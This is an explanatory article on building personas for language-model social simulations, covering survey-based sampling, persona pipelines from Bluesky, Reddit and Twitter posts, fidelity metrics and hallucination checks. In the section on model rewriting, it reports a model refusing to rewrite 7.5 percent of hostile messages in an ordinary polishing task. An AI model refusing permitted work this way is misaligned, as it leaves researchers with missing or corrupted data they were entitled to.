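# Building personas for language-model simulations from social media histories and from population statistics

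## What is a persona, and what can it be made from?

In research on simulated people, a persona is a text or list of attributes that a researcher gives to a large language model so that the model answers or acts as a particular person. Social scientists, market researchers and people who study online platforms use thousands of personas as stand-ins for survey respondents, voters or social network users, mainly because simulations are cheaper and faster than studies of real people. A survey of real people takes weeks to field, while a simulated population answers within minutes. An experiment on what people see in their feeds may also need the cooperation of a company that doesn't want to give it.

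The quality of the simulated answers depends heavily on the personas, which researchers get in two main ways. A *history-based persona* comes from the posts or other recorded behaviour of one real user. A *sampled persona* starts from census or survey statistics. A program draws traits such as age, sex and region in the proportions found in the population, and a language model usually fills in the rest. Either method can use a *writing model*, which composes the persona, and an *answering model*, which plays it in the simulation. The same model can fill both roles. The *persona pool* is the full set of personas from which a researcher chooses a simulated population.

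### How a model plays a person

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the phrase "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. A persona relies on the same effect. If the text before a question about taxes describes a strong Republican from Texas, the model gives more weight to answers that its training text associates with such people.

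To simulate a survey, the researcher writes a prompt that contains an instruction to answer as the person described, followed by the persona and a question with answer options. The model picks an option. The researcher repeats this for each persona and counts how many chose each option. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated US presidential elections this way in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, with 1,000 personas per state. Argyle and colleagues instead measured the probability that the model would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate, and counted a Republican vote when the Republican candidate's probability was above one half.

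On a simulated social network, the model responds to a feed instead of a question. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) uses a platform where each simulated user reads ten posts and then reposts one, shares a news headline with a comment, or does nothing. After a repost, the model also sees the short public biography and follower count of the post's author and decides whether to follow them. Every call includes the persona in the prompt. Over 5,000 such steps, 500 simulated users form a follower network that the researchers can compare with real ones.

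Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale with much less detailed personas in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. Their 15,000 simulated users each had little more than a name, an age, a gender and a level of education, the last three drawn from real distributions. In each of 20 rounds, a user got 40 posts, and the model returned all the user's likes, comments, reposts and follows at once. As memory, the prompt also included the feeds and actions from the five most recent rounds. The analysis covers the 13,835 users who took at least one action.

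Small changes to a persona can greatly change a simulation's results. Michailidis and colleagues kept the platform fixed and deleted a few partisan sentences from the personas, such as the one stating whom the person voted for. Before the deletion, the parties were almost completely separated in the simulated network. Afterward, the share of cross-party ties was close to that on real Twitter.

### Where the practice came from

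Personas are older than language models. Product designers and marketers have written descriptions of typical customers since the 2000s, first from surveys and interviews and later from large sets of platform data (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025, *Whose Personae?*). Design teams used these personas to keep their users in mind and did not expect them to answer questionnaires.

Argyle and colleagues took that step with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and turned each into a first-person backstory in the style of "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white." They called the method *silicon sampling*, and the reasoning behind it is statistical. A model's training text comes from an unrepresentative mix of people, so a model with no persona gives answers from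 the wrong mix. Write $V$ for a vote and $B$ for a backstory. The share of votes in the population is then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

The model supplies the first factor, how people with a given background vote, and the survey supplies the second, how common each background is. The correction therefore works only as well as the model estimates the first factor. In this test, the estimates were fairly close overall. The average simulated probability of voting for Donald Trump was 0.432 in 2016, against 0.477 among the real respondents, and 0.472 in 2020, against 0.412. The fit was bad for voters who lean to neither party. Argyle and colleagues expected the totals to agree, but did not expect each simulated respondent to repeat the answers of the person behind the backstory.

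The other ancestor is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which filled a small video-game town with 25 characters, each described in one paragraph. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, lives with his wife and son, and knows some of the neighbours. The software stored each phrase of the paragraph as a memory, added new memories as the character met others, and had the model plan the character's day from these memories. One character started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party; the characters passed on invitations, and five turned up. The researchers wanted believable behaviour, so they could invent John Lin and did not need a real person to compare him with.

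Much of the work since then has used Argyle and colleagues' method without their care over who is in the sample. Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 that gave personas to language models. Only 35 percent discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43 percent targeted an undifferentiated "general population".

### Sources, from the least real data to the most

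At the bottom of the scale, a model makes people up. Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHIA*, describe one such method, Anthology, in which a model writes life stories at a high "temperature", which makes its output more random. This costs little and yields any number of stories, but the mix of people depends on what the model happens to produce. PersonaHub, one of the large ready-made collections that *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) covers, builds its personas from web text instead. They therefore have a basis in real text, but not in data on how common such people are.

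Personas can also be built from census shares. A *marginal distribution* gives the shares for one attribute, such as the share of people over 65. A *joint distribution* gives the shares for combinations, such as women over 65 who live alone. A program that draws each attribute from its own marginal distribution will produce impossible people; Li and colleagues, in their election study, mention someone who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. To avoid this, the program can draw from a table of combinations or from *microdata*, the individual records of a census or survey, with one row per respondent. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), a sampling program draws such a set of attributes (age, education, occupation, income and the like), and a model then writes a fuller description around them. The people are fictitious, but the totals are meant to match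 the population.

A persona can also be built from one real survey respondent's answers. The amount of detail varies widely. Argyle and colleagues used about ten facts per person. Michailidis and colleagues used many more and converted ratings into feelings, so a respondent who gave an organisation 10 points or fewer out of 100 "hates" it, and one who gave 90 or more "loves" it. The most detailed of these sources is *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset with the answers of over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) builds its simulated people from the same data, with about 128,000 characters of text for each.

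Personas can also be built from long interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 US adults for two hours each. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

The last source for a persona is a user's posting history. Rahimzadeh and colleagues selected users of the social network Bluesky who had written 100 to 1,000 posts in two years, and had a writing model turn each user's posts into a first-person life story. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, used up to 30 of a user's replies, each with the post it answered. They compared a short written profile with the raw replies as input to the answering model.

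This order is rough. Five hundred survey answers make a longer text than a two-hour interview, and a history of a thousand posts may never address the researcher's question. Survey respondents answer questions on topics they may not care about, while social media users choose what to write about, and people who never post leave no history.

Two invented examples show what the main kinds look like. This is a sampled persona:

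> Woman, 52, Ohio, married, high-school diploma, works in retail, household income $48,000. Denise runs the garden section of a hardware store and has worked there since her children started school. She goes to church most Sundays, worries about the price of groceries, and likes to be the one who hosts Thanksgiving.

And this is a history-based one:

> I fit and repair boilers, and most of what I post is about that or about my football club, who haven't won away since October. I had a long argument online about the bus cuts because my mum can't get to the hospital without the number 14. I don't trust either big party. I'm sarcastic, and I say sorry when I've been unfair.

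Only the opening line of the first persona is based on data. The writing model added the garden section, the church and Thanksgiving as plausible details. Denise is not a real person, although many women fit the opening line. Every sentence of the boiler fitter's persona is based on posts, but it lacks an age and an income, and a researcher who needs them must have a model guess them. He would also be a real man, and a neighbour might recognise him.

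### Matching a person and matching a population

*Individual fidelity* is how closely a simulated person matches the real person they represent. *Population fidelity* is how closely the distribution of answers in a simulated group matches the distribution in the real group. Denise can contribute only to population fidelity, because she doesn't represent a specific real person.

A simulation can easily match a population without matching the individuals in it, or the reverse. Suppose that out of 100 real people, 50 agree with a statement, 20 are neutral and 30 disagree. A simulation that assigns exactly these 100 answers at random to the simulated people has perfect population fidelity, but each simulated person matches their real counterpart only 38 percent of the time on average (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3²). If the simulation instead assigns "agree" to everyone, it is right about 50 of the 100 people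 but loses all the neutral and disagreeing answers. So when a persona contains little information relevant to a question, the best guess for each person is the most common answer, but a simulation that always makes the best guess gets the population wrong. On the 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard US survey, that Park and colleagues used in the interview study, giving everyone the sample's most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time.

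Language models seem to lean towards the typical answer for a persona's profile rather than the answer of the person it was built from. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared answers to 15 attitude questions. The simulations used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Their answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched person, but 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people who share the profile. Real people's own answers correlated 0.44 with that average. The models also gave the typical answer too consistently. Asking the same persona again does not help much, because the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the variation among real people that the profile leaves unexplained.

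Accurate group averages are no evidence that the simulated individuals are accurate either. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents from 30 European Social Survey countries on 42 questions. In the better of two small open models, simulated and real country averages correlated at 0.44 for the median question. Within countries, the median correlation between simulated people and their real counterparts was 0.028 at best. An ordinary regression on five demographic facts reaches 0.21, so the profiles contained information that the models failed to use. Most of the accuracy of the averages came from naming the country. Adding the country to a profile of gender, age and birth year raised the median correlation for country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Countries with more accurate averages did not have more accurate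 simulated individuals; if anything, theirs were slightly less accurate.

Simulations that predict individuals accurately can still misrepresent the group. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, the most accurate prompted simulations varied too little, with a standard deviation 0.87 times that of the participants. Their opinions on different questions were also too strongly correlated, which would not show up in a check of one question at a time. The average correlation between pairs of questions was 0.21, compared with 0.12 in the real data.

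### Two distances

Population fidelity needs a number, and two are in common use. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If the real shares are 50/20/30, as above, and a simulation gives 70/20/10, the differences are 0.20, 0 and 0.20. The distance is half their sum, or 0.20.

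The *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, also takes account of how far apart the answers lie. It is the least amount of probability, times the distance it must move, that turns one distribution into the other. In the example, 20 percent of the probability has to travel from "disagree" to "agree", which is two answer steps, and 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 steps. Many researchers divide by the length of the scale, here two steps, and get 0.20. A second simulation shows why the choice matters:

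| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance, in answer steps | Wasserstein distance, divided by scale length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 50% | 20% | 30% | | | |
| Simulation A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Simulation B | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Simulation A turns opponents into supporters, and simulation B turns them into neutrals. Total variation distance treats the two errors alike. This is right for answers with no natural order, such as party names, but the Wasserstein distance is more informative for a scale from "agree" to "disagree". With only two options, the divided version of the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.

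A total variation distance of 0.20 also means that at least 20 of every 100 simulated people gave a different answer from the person they represent, however they are paired. A small distance doesn't guarantee that individual answers match. In the random dealing of answers, the distance is 0, but 62 of every 100 simulated people are wrong on average.

Published scores need careful comparison because papers report distances differently. The interview study by Park and colleagues reports the earth mover's distance in answer steps, with 0.31 for personas that have demographic facts only. The election study by Li and colleagues subtracts the Wasserstein distance from 1, so higher is better. A low distance may also be less impressive than it looks. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), the simulation's total variation distance was 0.0449 on questions held back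 from training, but using the national figure as the prediction already gave 0.0556.

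## How is a persona written from someone's posts?

To turn posting histories into personas, a pipeline collects the posts, decides which users to keep, cleans the text, has a model write the personas and checks the results. Two systems do this very differently. Synthia, by Rahimzadeh and colleagues, writes a first-person life story of about 300 words for each of roughly 3,000 Bluesky users. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, a Microsoft-led group (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) describes about 160,000 users of Reddit, Twitter and a blogging site, each in a third-person paragraph of at most 100 words. Their method then selects personas whose answers resemble those of a real population.

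### From millions of posts to thousands of people

Rahimzadeh and colleagues chose Bluesky because its terms allow others to redistribute public posts. They removed duplicates, posts with impossible dates and posts in languages other than English. These filters and the limit of 100 to 1,000 posts per account left about 170 million posts from 650,000 users. To compare Synthia fairly with other persona sets, they randomly sampled about 3,000 users, the size of the smallest rival set. The personas come from 667,842 posts, with an average of 234 posts per user and 15 words per post, so the writing model had around 3,600 words for each person.

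Hu and colleagues did not gather their own texts. They reused the data and most of the processing from *HumanLLM* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project that trains language models on the online histories of real people. Their counts at each stage are:

| Stage | Reddit | Twitter | Blogs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts at the start | 47.2 million | 88.1 million | 681,000 | 136 million |
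| Texts left after rules on length and type | 4 million | 1.7 million | 500,000 | 6.2 million |
| Texts left after a model's quality and harm labels | 2.8 million | 673,000 | 368,000 | 3.8 million |
| Personas written | 102,861 | 75,243 | 41,607 | 219,711 |
| Personas kept | 75,661 | 54,010 | 30,738 | 160,409 |

More than half of the blog posts pass the text filters, but only 6 percent of the Reddit posts and 0.8 percent of the tweets do. An author also needs at least six surviving posts to get a persona. Even so, the histories are short, with an average of at most nine tweets per person (673,000 tweets from 75,243 people) and at most 27 posts per person on Reddit.

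Hu and colleagues describe the blog corpus as the work of a little over 19,000 bloggers, yet they count 41,607 blog personas before checking. Either the pipeline made several personas from some bloggers or one of the counts is wrong.

### What each filter selects for

Synthia set a lower limit of 100 posts because, with fewer, the personas came out very short or the model invented material to fill them. This limit also excludes people who mostly read, who may differ from frequent posters in ways that matter for a survey. Synthia set an upper limit of 1,000 posts because longer histories did not fit into the writing model's input. At 15 words per post, 1,000 posts are only 15,000 words, which current models handle easily, so a new pipeline has little reason to copy the upper limit.

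Synthia also leaves out replies and reposts. People argue, apologise and comfort each other in replies, and a repost often signals agreement. The invented boiler fitter from the previous section had a long argument about bus cuts and says sorry when he has been unfair. Both details would come mainly from his replies, so a Synthia persona would probably include his interest in boilers and football but omit the argument and the apologies.

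Hu and colleagues drop all tweets under 300 characters to find texts with some story in them. In 2023, when the tweet collection appeared, ordinary Twitter accounts could write at most 280 characters. A tweet of 300 characters therefore came from a paying subscriber with a higher limit, or it included text that Twitter does not count in full, such as long links and the usernames at the start of a reply. The pipeline removes links and usernames only after measuring length, so some of the remaining tweets may be short after cleaning. It also requires six such tweets from one author, which is odd for a sample of Twitter users.

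A Reddit post needs a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of at least 2 and at least two comments, so the filter removes posts that a community disliked or ignored. Blog posts must contain a first-person pronoun, which favours people who write about themselves.

The model Llama-3.3-70B then labels each remaining text for quality and harm. It gives the "high" label to texts that record events in a person's life or reveal thoughts and feelings. Advertisements, job posts, and posts full of hashtags, emojis or non-English words get "low". This step removes 60 percent of the remaining tweets, compared with 30 percent of the Reddit posts and 26 percent of the blog posts. The harm label removes texts with violence, pornography or privacy violations. If someone writes about being assaulted, the filter could remove the posts that reveal the most about their life. Hu and colleagues concede that it can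 under-represent adversity and social tension.

The people who pass all these filters write in English, at some length, about their own lives and in a way that others like. Many wrote a long time ago. The Reddit posts date from 2006 to 2023, and the blog corpus was already public in 2006. A persona built from one of those blogs may accurately describe the blogger at a time before they owned a smartphone.

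### Letting a model clean the posts

Before Synthia's writing model gets the posts, a program removes usernames, links, email addresses, phone numbers, names and street addresses, mainly to protect the users. The rest stays in the user's own words. Hu and colleagues instead have Llama-3.3-70B rewrite every post. They tell it to remove links, hashtags, emojis, leftover formatting and stray foreign phrases, but to keep the sentence structure and tone and not to paraphrase.

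Models don't always follow such limits. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had four open models polish messages that people had rated for hostility, politeness and other qualities, and measured how well a trained classifier could still rank the messages. One of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, is a much smaller relative of the model that Hu and colleagues use. After a general request to polish, it kept only 42 percent of the hostility signal and 67 percent of the politeness signal, and it deleted profanity from 82 percent of the messages that contained any. It also refused to rewrite 7.5 percent of the messages in the hostility set, nearly all of them at the hostile end. In a persona pipeline, a refused post would either be missing from the person's history or be replaced there by a refusal message.

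How much of the hostility signal a model keeps depends heavily on the request. When Chen and Chen asked the same model to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, it kept 98 percent of the signal. When they asked it to polish the text but preserve the writer's exact tone, it changed 37 percent of the words and kept 64 percent of the signal. Qwen3-14B changed almost nothing when given that second request.

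Larger models show a similar tendency. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three used fewer first-person pronouns and contractions, and longer words, whether they were asked to improve the story or just rewrite it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller but did not reverse any of them.

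Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that language models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had ended an essay with the view that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In the corrected version, America is not ready until it can introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages, which replaces the student's doubt with support for introducing them later. But the models also received an expert's feedback on the essay, which invites larger changes than a cleaning prompt does.

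Hu and colleagues' prompt is closest to the grammar-only request. In their own check, four annotators compared 210 original posts with the rewritten versions and rated 207 as faithful. The rating guidelines cover facts, experiences, opinions and emotions, but not style, so a rewrite that dropped a post's swearing but kept its complaint could still be rated faithful.

Rewriting also brought the personas' personality scores closer to those of real people. Hu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B fill in a personality questionnaire as each persona, and compared the distribution of scores with that of about a million people. The average Wasserstein distance per trait was 0.22 with the full pipeline and 0.32 without the rewriting. This comparison shows that skipping the step makes the match worse, but not that a model has to do the cleaning. A simple program can remove links, hashtags and usernames without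 changing the rest, which is safer for personas that should keep someone's anger or sarcasm.

### Writing the persona

Both pipelines then join a user's posts into one long text and give it to the writing model. Rahimzadeh and colleagues use Gemma-3-27B and ask for a comprehensive first-person backstory. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation in the wording. The personas run from 194 to 559 words and average 311.

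A life story needs beginnings and turning points, which posts rarely contain. In the example that Rahimzadeh and colleagues publish, the posts mention rejection emails, a cat, a tarot deck the user was given, and an order the user will place if some Christmas money arrives. In the persona the model wrote, the narrator "discovered a used tarot deck" and has already received the money and placed the order. The narrator's love of art also took a new turn after the narrator found a local art scene, which does not appear in any of the posts printed alongside. These details are plausible, but the printed posts don't support them.

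Hu and colleagues ask their writing model, again Llama-3.3-70B, for only one paragraph, beginning with words like "The user is a...". It may include age, job, nationality, marital status, values, interests and emotional tone, but only where the posts explicitly support them. If the posts do not contain enough for a good persona, the model must output NULL. Lei and colleagues prefer free text to a form with fixed fields because nobody's posts cover everything, so a form would be full of gaps.

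The model still guesses under these rules. One published persona describes a young man who is "likely in a relationship" and lives "possibly in Canada, given the mention of T&T and Tim Horton's". The words "likely" and "possibly" mark these details as guesses for the answering model. Synthia's personas are written in the first person and describe the narrators' lives without such hedges.

### Checking the claims against the posts

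Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured how much of a persona its posts support. A model splits the persona into single claims, a search finds the user's most relevant posts for each claim, and a model labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. With $S$ supported, $C$ contradicted and $U$ unverifiable claims out of $N$, the faithfulness and the hallucination rate are

$$F = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad H = \frac{C+U}{N} = 1 - F.$$

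An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a user has written these posts:

> Fourth night shift in a row. The vending machine and I are on first-name terms.
>
> PASSED my driving test!! Third go, aged 34, never give up
>
> Allotment score this week: slugs 9, lettuces 0
>
> My sister's twins are two today and I'm still their favourite aunt
>
> Moved back to Leeds in March and forgot how much it rains here

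The writing model turns them into this persona:

> I'm 34, I live in Leeds and I work night shifts. I passed my driving test on the third attempt, which taught me not to give up. I grow vegetables on my allotment, though slugs usually eat most of them. My two-year-old twins matter more to me than anything else. Money was tight when I was growing up, so I don't take much for granted.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
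|---|---|---|
| She is 34 | Driving test post | Supported |
| She lives in Leeds | Post about moving back | Supported |
| She works night shifts | Vending machine post | Supported |
| She passed her driving test at the third attempt | Driving test post | Supported |
| She grows vegetables on an allotment | Slug post | Supported |
| Slugs eat her vegetables | Slug post | Supported |
| She has two-year-old twins | The twins are her sister's | Contradicted |
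| Her family had little money | None | Unverifiable |

Six of the eight claims have support, so the faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hallucination rate is 0.25. The unsupported claim about a childhood without money might still be true, but the one about the twins makes an aunt a mother, so in a simulation the model would answer questions about childcare or parental leave as a mother.

For 250 real Synthia personas, Rahimzadeh and colleagues had models do the labelling and corrected the mistakes by hand. The share of supported claims rose with the number of posts that went into the persona:

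| Posts used | Under 20 | 20–50 | 50–100 | 100–200 | Over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The lowest three ranges lie below Synthia's minimum of 100 posts, probably because that minimum counted replies and reposts, which the pipeline later drops. Beyond about 100 posts, more material hardly helps, so a lack of posts is unlikely to explain the quarter of claims that remain unsupported. A more plausible cause is the request for a complete life story, which has to include a childhood that the posts may never mention.

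The test is somewhat harsh, because a fair impression that rests on fifty posts together can look unsupported next to the few posts the search returns. It also does not penalize omissions, so a persona with a single true sentence would score 1. The score does not separate reasonable guesses from inventions either, but *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) uses four labels that do. A claim is grounded if it restates what the user said, reasonable if it is one common-sense step away, a stereotype if it comes from the user's job or demographic group, and fabricated if it has no basis. Under these labels, the poor childhood in the persona above is fabricated, and making the woman a nurse because she works nights would have been a stereotype.

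Sun and colleagues gave 12 current models three facts about a person and asked for personal texts such as a dating profile or a description of the person's flat. Between 35 and 49 percent of each model's claims were stereotypes or fabrications, with fabrications about three times as common as stereotypes. The combined rate was 27 percent for the most concrete kind of task and 59 percent for the most imaginative. A model working from an ordinary posting history has far more information than three facts, so these rates overestimate the problem for a pipeline like Synthia. But they show what a model does when it has to fill a page with little information about the person, which is close to writing a life story from fewer than 20 short posts.

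### Contradictions inside a persona

A persona can also contradict itself. Researchers can check for this without any posts, so the test also works for people a model has made up entirely. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared Synthia with Anthology, in which a model writes life stories from scratch, and with short descriptions that people had written for a dialogue dataset. They asked a judge model to list every pair of passages in a persona that visibly contradict each other.

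| Persona set | Average length in words | Share with a contradiction | Contradictions per persona | Contradictions per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology (wholly synthetic) | 377 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Synthia | 311 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Written by people | 33 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Rahimzadeh and colleagues write the first two shares as "0.63% vs. 0.18%" in their text, but they must mean 63 and 18 percent. If only 0.63 percent of the Anthology personas had contradictions, those personas would need about 150 contradictions each to produce the overall average of 0.96 per persona.

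The human-written descriptions contain few contradictions mainly because they are short. Synthia has half as many contradictions per 100 words as they do (last column, calculated from the others).

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human annotators 69 percent of the time. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which agreed 61 and 56 percent of the time. With a better judge, a gap as large as 63 against 18 percent would probably remain, but the exact shares might change. The definition of a contradiction is also loose. In one published example, an Anthology narrator thinks that *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* came out around the same time. The films are thirty years apart, but this is a factual mistake that plenty of real people would make. In another, a Synthia narrator from a wealthy family wants to help his immigrant parents with their living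 expenses, which could easily be true of a family that lost its money.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute much of Synthia's better match with survey answers to its lower number of contradictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the human-written descriptions had the lowest share of contradictions and were still the furthest from the real answers on one of the two surveys. A consistent persona can also be false. The persona of the woman from Leeds contains no contradictions, but it describes someone else's children as hers.

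### Critic models and human raters

Synthia's tests measure the quality of a finished set of personas. Hu and colleagues also use a test to discard personas. A *critic model* compares each persona with the posts and scores it from 1 to 10 on hallucination (10 means none), coverage of the person's main traits, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. A persona stays only if it scores above 8 overall and above 7 on everything else. Lei and colleagues introduced this step because some of their model-written profiles described experiences the users had never had. In Hu and colleagues' pipeline, the step removes 27 percent of the personas, and without it the distance to the real personality scores rises from 0.22 to 0.27.

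The limits are less strict than they look, because a persona in which the model inferred a few facts "very confidently" gets an 8 for hallucination under the scoring guide and still passes. The critic also removes some users from the pool, because those who reveal little about themselves are more likely to get a thin persona with a low coverage score, or no persona at all.

Lei and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-72B to critique texts written by a Llama model. A separate critic is a sensible choice. When Sun and colleagues had the 12 models in their study audit their own claims, the models that flagged the fewest unsupported claims tended to have made the most, though this correlation is uncertain with so few models. Within a single model, the self-audit did help separate better claims from worse ones.

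People who check personas against their sources mostly find them accurate. Hu and colleagues had four annotators compare 210 personas with the posts, and 208 were judged faithful. Raters gave 120 samples of Lei and colleagues' model-written data an average of 4.65 out of 5, with moderate agreement. For *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), one of the researchers checked 50 profiles against the Wikipedia user pages they came from and found them all supported, apart from slips such as "42 years" for "45 years". Those pages are an easy source because people write them to introduce themselves.

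Posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan are a harder case, and Hu and colleagues would have deleted many of them as harmful. Annotators for *PersonaHate* (2026) gave personas written from such posts an average of 4.20 out of 5 for faithfulness and flagged 3.2 percent as stereotyped. A model can apparently describe hostile people quite faithfully, so a researcher who needs them in a simulation can leave out the harm filter without ruining the personas.

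The pass rate of 208 out of 210 and Synthia's 0.75 measure different things. A rater judging a whole paragraph can pass it despite a small invented detail, which a claim-by-claim count would record. The texts also differ, and a model has fewer chances to invent something in a 100-word summary that may leave things out than in a life story three times as long. Researchers who need each detail to be accurate are better off starting with the short summary and checking it claim by claim.

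## Should the model be given a profile or the posts themselves?

A researcher who has someone's posts can turn them into a persona text or give the answering model the posts themselves and let it infer what kind of person wrote them. Schwager and colleagues call the written description *explicit conditioning* and the use of past behaviour in the prompt *implicit conditioning*. For the invented boiler fitter, the explicit version includes the sentence "I'm sarcastic, and I say sorry when I've been unfair." The implicit version includes a sarcastic reply about a late bus and, a few replies later, an apology.

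A profile of a few hundred words can cover years of posts, which keeps down the cost of a simulation with thousands of calls. A profile is also easier for people to check. The system in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) condenses people's past privacy choices into a readable text, partly because users can't realistically go through raw logs to correct a wrong inference. But if the model writing the profile invents, softens or leaves out something, the error carries over to the model that answers from it. Describing a person's style also loses much of it, since a word like "sarcastic" fits millions of people.

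Raw posts keep a person's spelling, usual post length, jokes and mix of topics. But a long history may not fit in the prompt, so someone has to choose which posts to include. The model may also copy the posts it is given. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) shows this with simulated users who talk about films. With a raw viewing history in the prompt, they mostly named films from that history, and the entropy of the titles, a measure of variety, was 6.4. With a summary instead, it was 9.3, close to the 10.1 of real people.

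### Predicting a reply that someone really wrote

Schwager and colleagues compared the two approaches by taking each user's replies to other people's posts, holding back the latest one and asking a model to write it. The English replies come from politically connected accounts on X, the German ones from political discussions on X, and the Luxembourgish ones from the comment pages of the broadcaster RTL. In each language, they tested on 650 users and used 3,800 others for *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model on examples of the task.

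The answering models were three open models with about 8 billion parameters each. In the implicit version, a model received between 3 and 29 earlier replies as its own turns in a chat, each following the post it answered. In the explicit version, the much larger Qwen3-235B read the same replies and wrote a profile under four headings (basics, language, worldview and behaviour), so the profile contains no evidence beyond what is in the replies.

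The main measure is *embedding distance*. A separate model converts the predicted and the real reply into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and the distance between the lists runs from 0 to 2, with lower values for closer meanings. The length ratio divides the length of the generated replies by the length of the real ones. For Llama-3.1-8B in English, the results were:

| What the model received besides the post | Embedding distance before fine-tuning | Embedding distance after fine-tuning | Length ratio before fine-tuning | Length ratio after fine-tuning |
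|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.418 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Profile | 0.513 | 0.407 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Profile and earlier replies | 0.420 | 0.397 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the user's earlier replies helped much more than the profile, and adding the profile to them helped little. With a profile alone, the model's replies were nearly five times too long. They were already 4.4 times too long without any information about the user, so the profile did not cause this. The prompt only asked the model to comment on the post and did not show that people on X tend to answer in a line or two. Around five earlier replies were enough to correct the length.

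A fine-tuned model given only the post reached a distance of 0.418, as good as the original model given both the profile and the replies. Adding information about the user lowered the fine-tuned model's distance by 0.021, compared with 0.195 for the original model. So the earlier replies probably helped the original model mostly by showing what a reply on X looks like, and only partly by giving information about the person. The experiment did not include a prompt with a stranger's replies, which would have separated the two effects. Schwager and colleagues nonetheless recommend general examples to researchers who lack a user's own posts.

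### What posts add when length is under control

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, avoided the length problem by asking for one-sentence replies. They ran nine open models on conversations from X, Bluesky and Reddit and trained a classifier to tell the generated replies from human ones. With a profile in the prompt, the classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For most models, the profile made no difference or made the replies slightly easier to detect. Adding ten of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding related earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10.

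The replies that sounded more human were further in meaning from what the user had really written. With the settings that best fooled the classifier, median similarity to the real reply fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. This seems to contradict Schwager and colleagues, who found that giving the model a user's earlier replies brought the meaning closer. A likely explanation is that their profile-only replies were far too long, and long texts contain things that a short reply doesn't. In their fine-tuned models, which produced replies of the right length, similarity was only 0.008 higher with the history than with the profile. Raw posts therefore have a clear advantage in style but at most a small one in content.

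Models do not fully capture a person's style from examples either. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few samples of an ordinary person's writing and a summary of what to write, and found that they still struggled to imitate the person.

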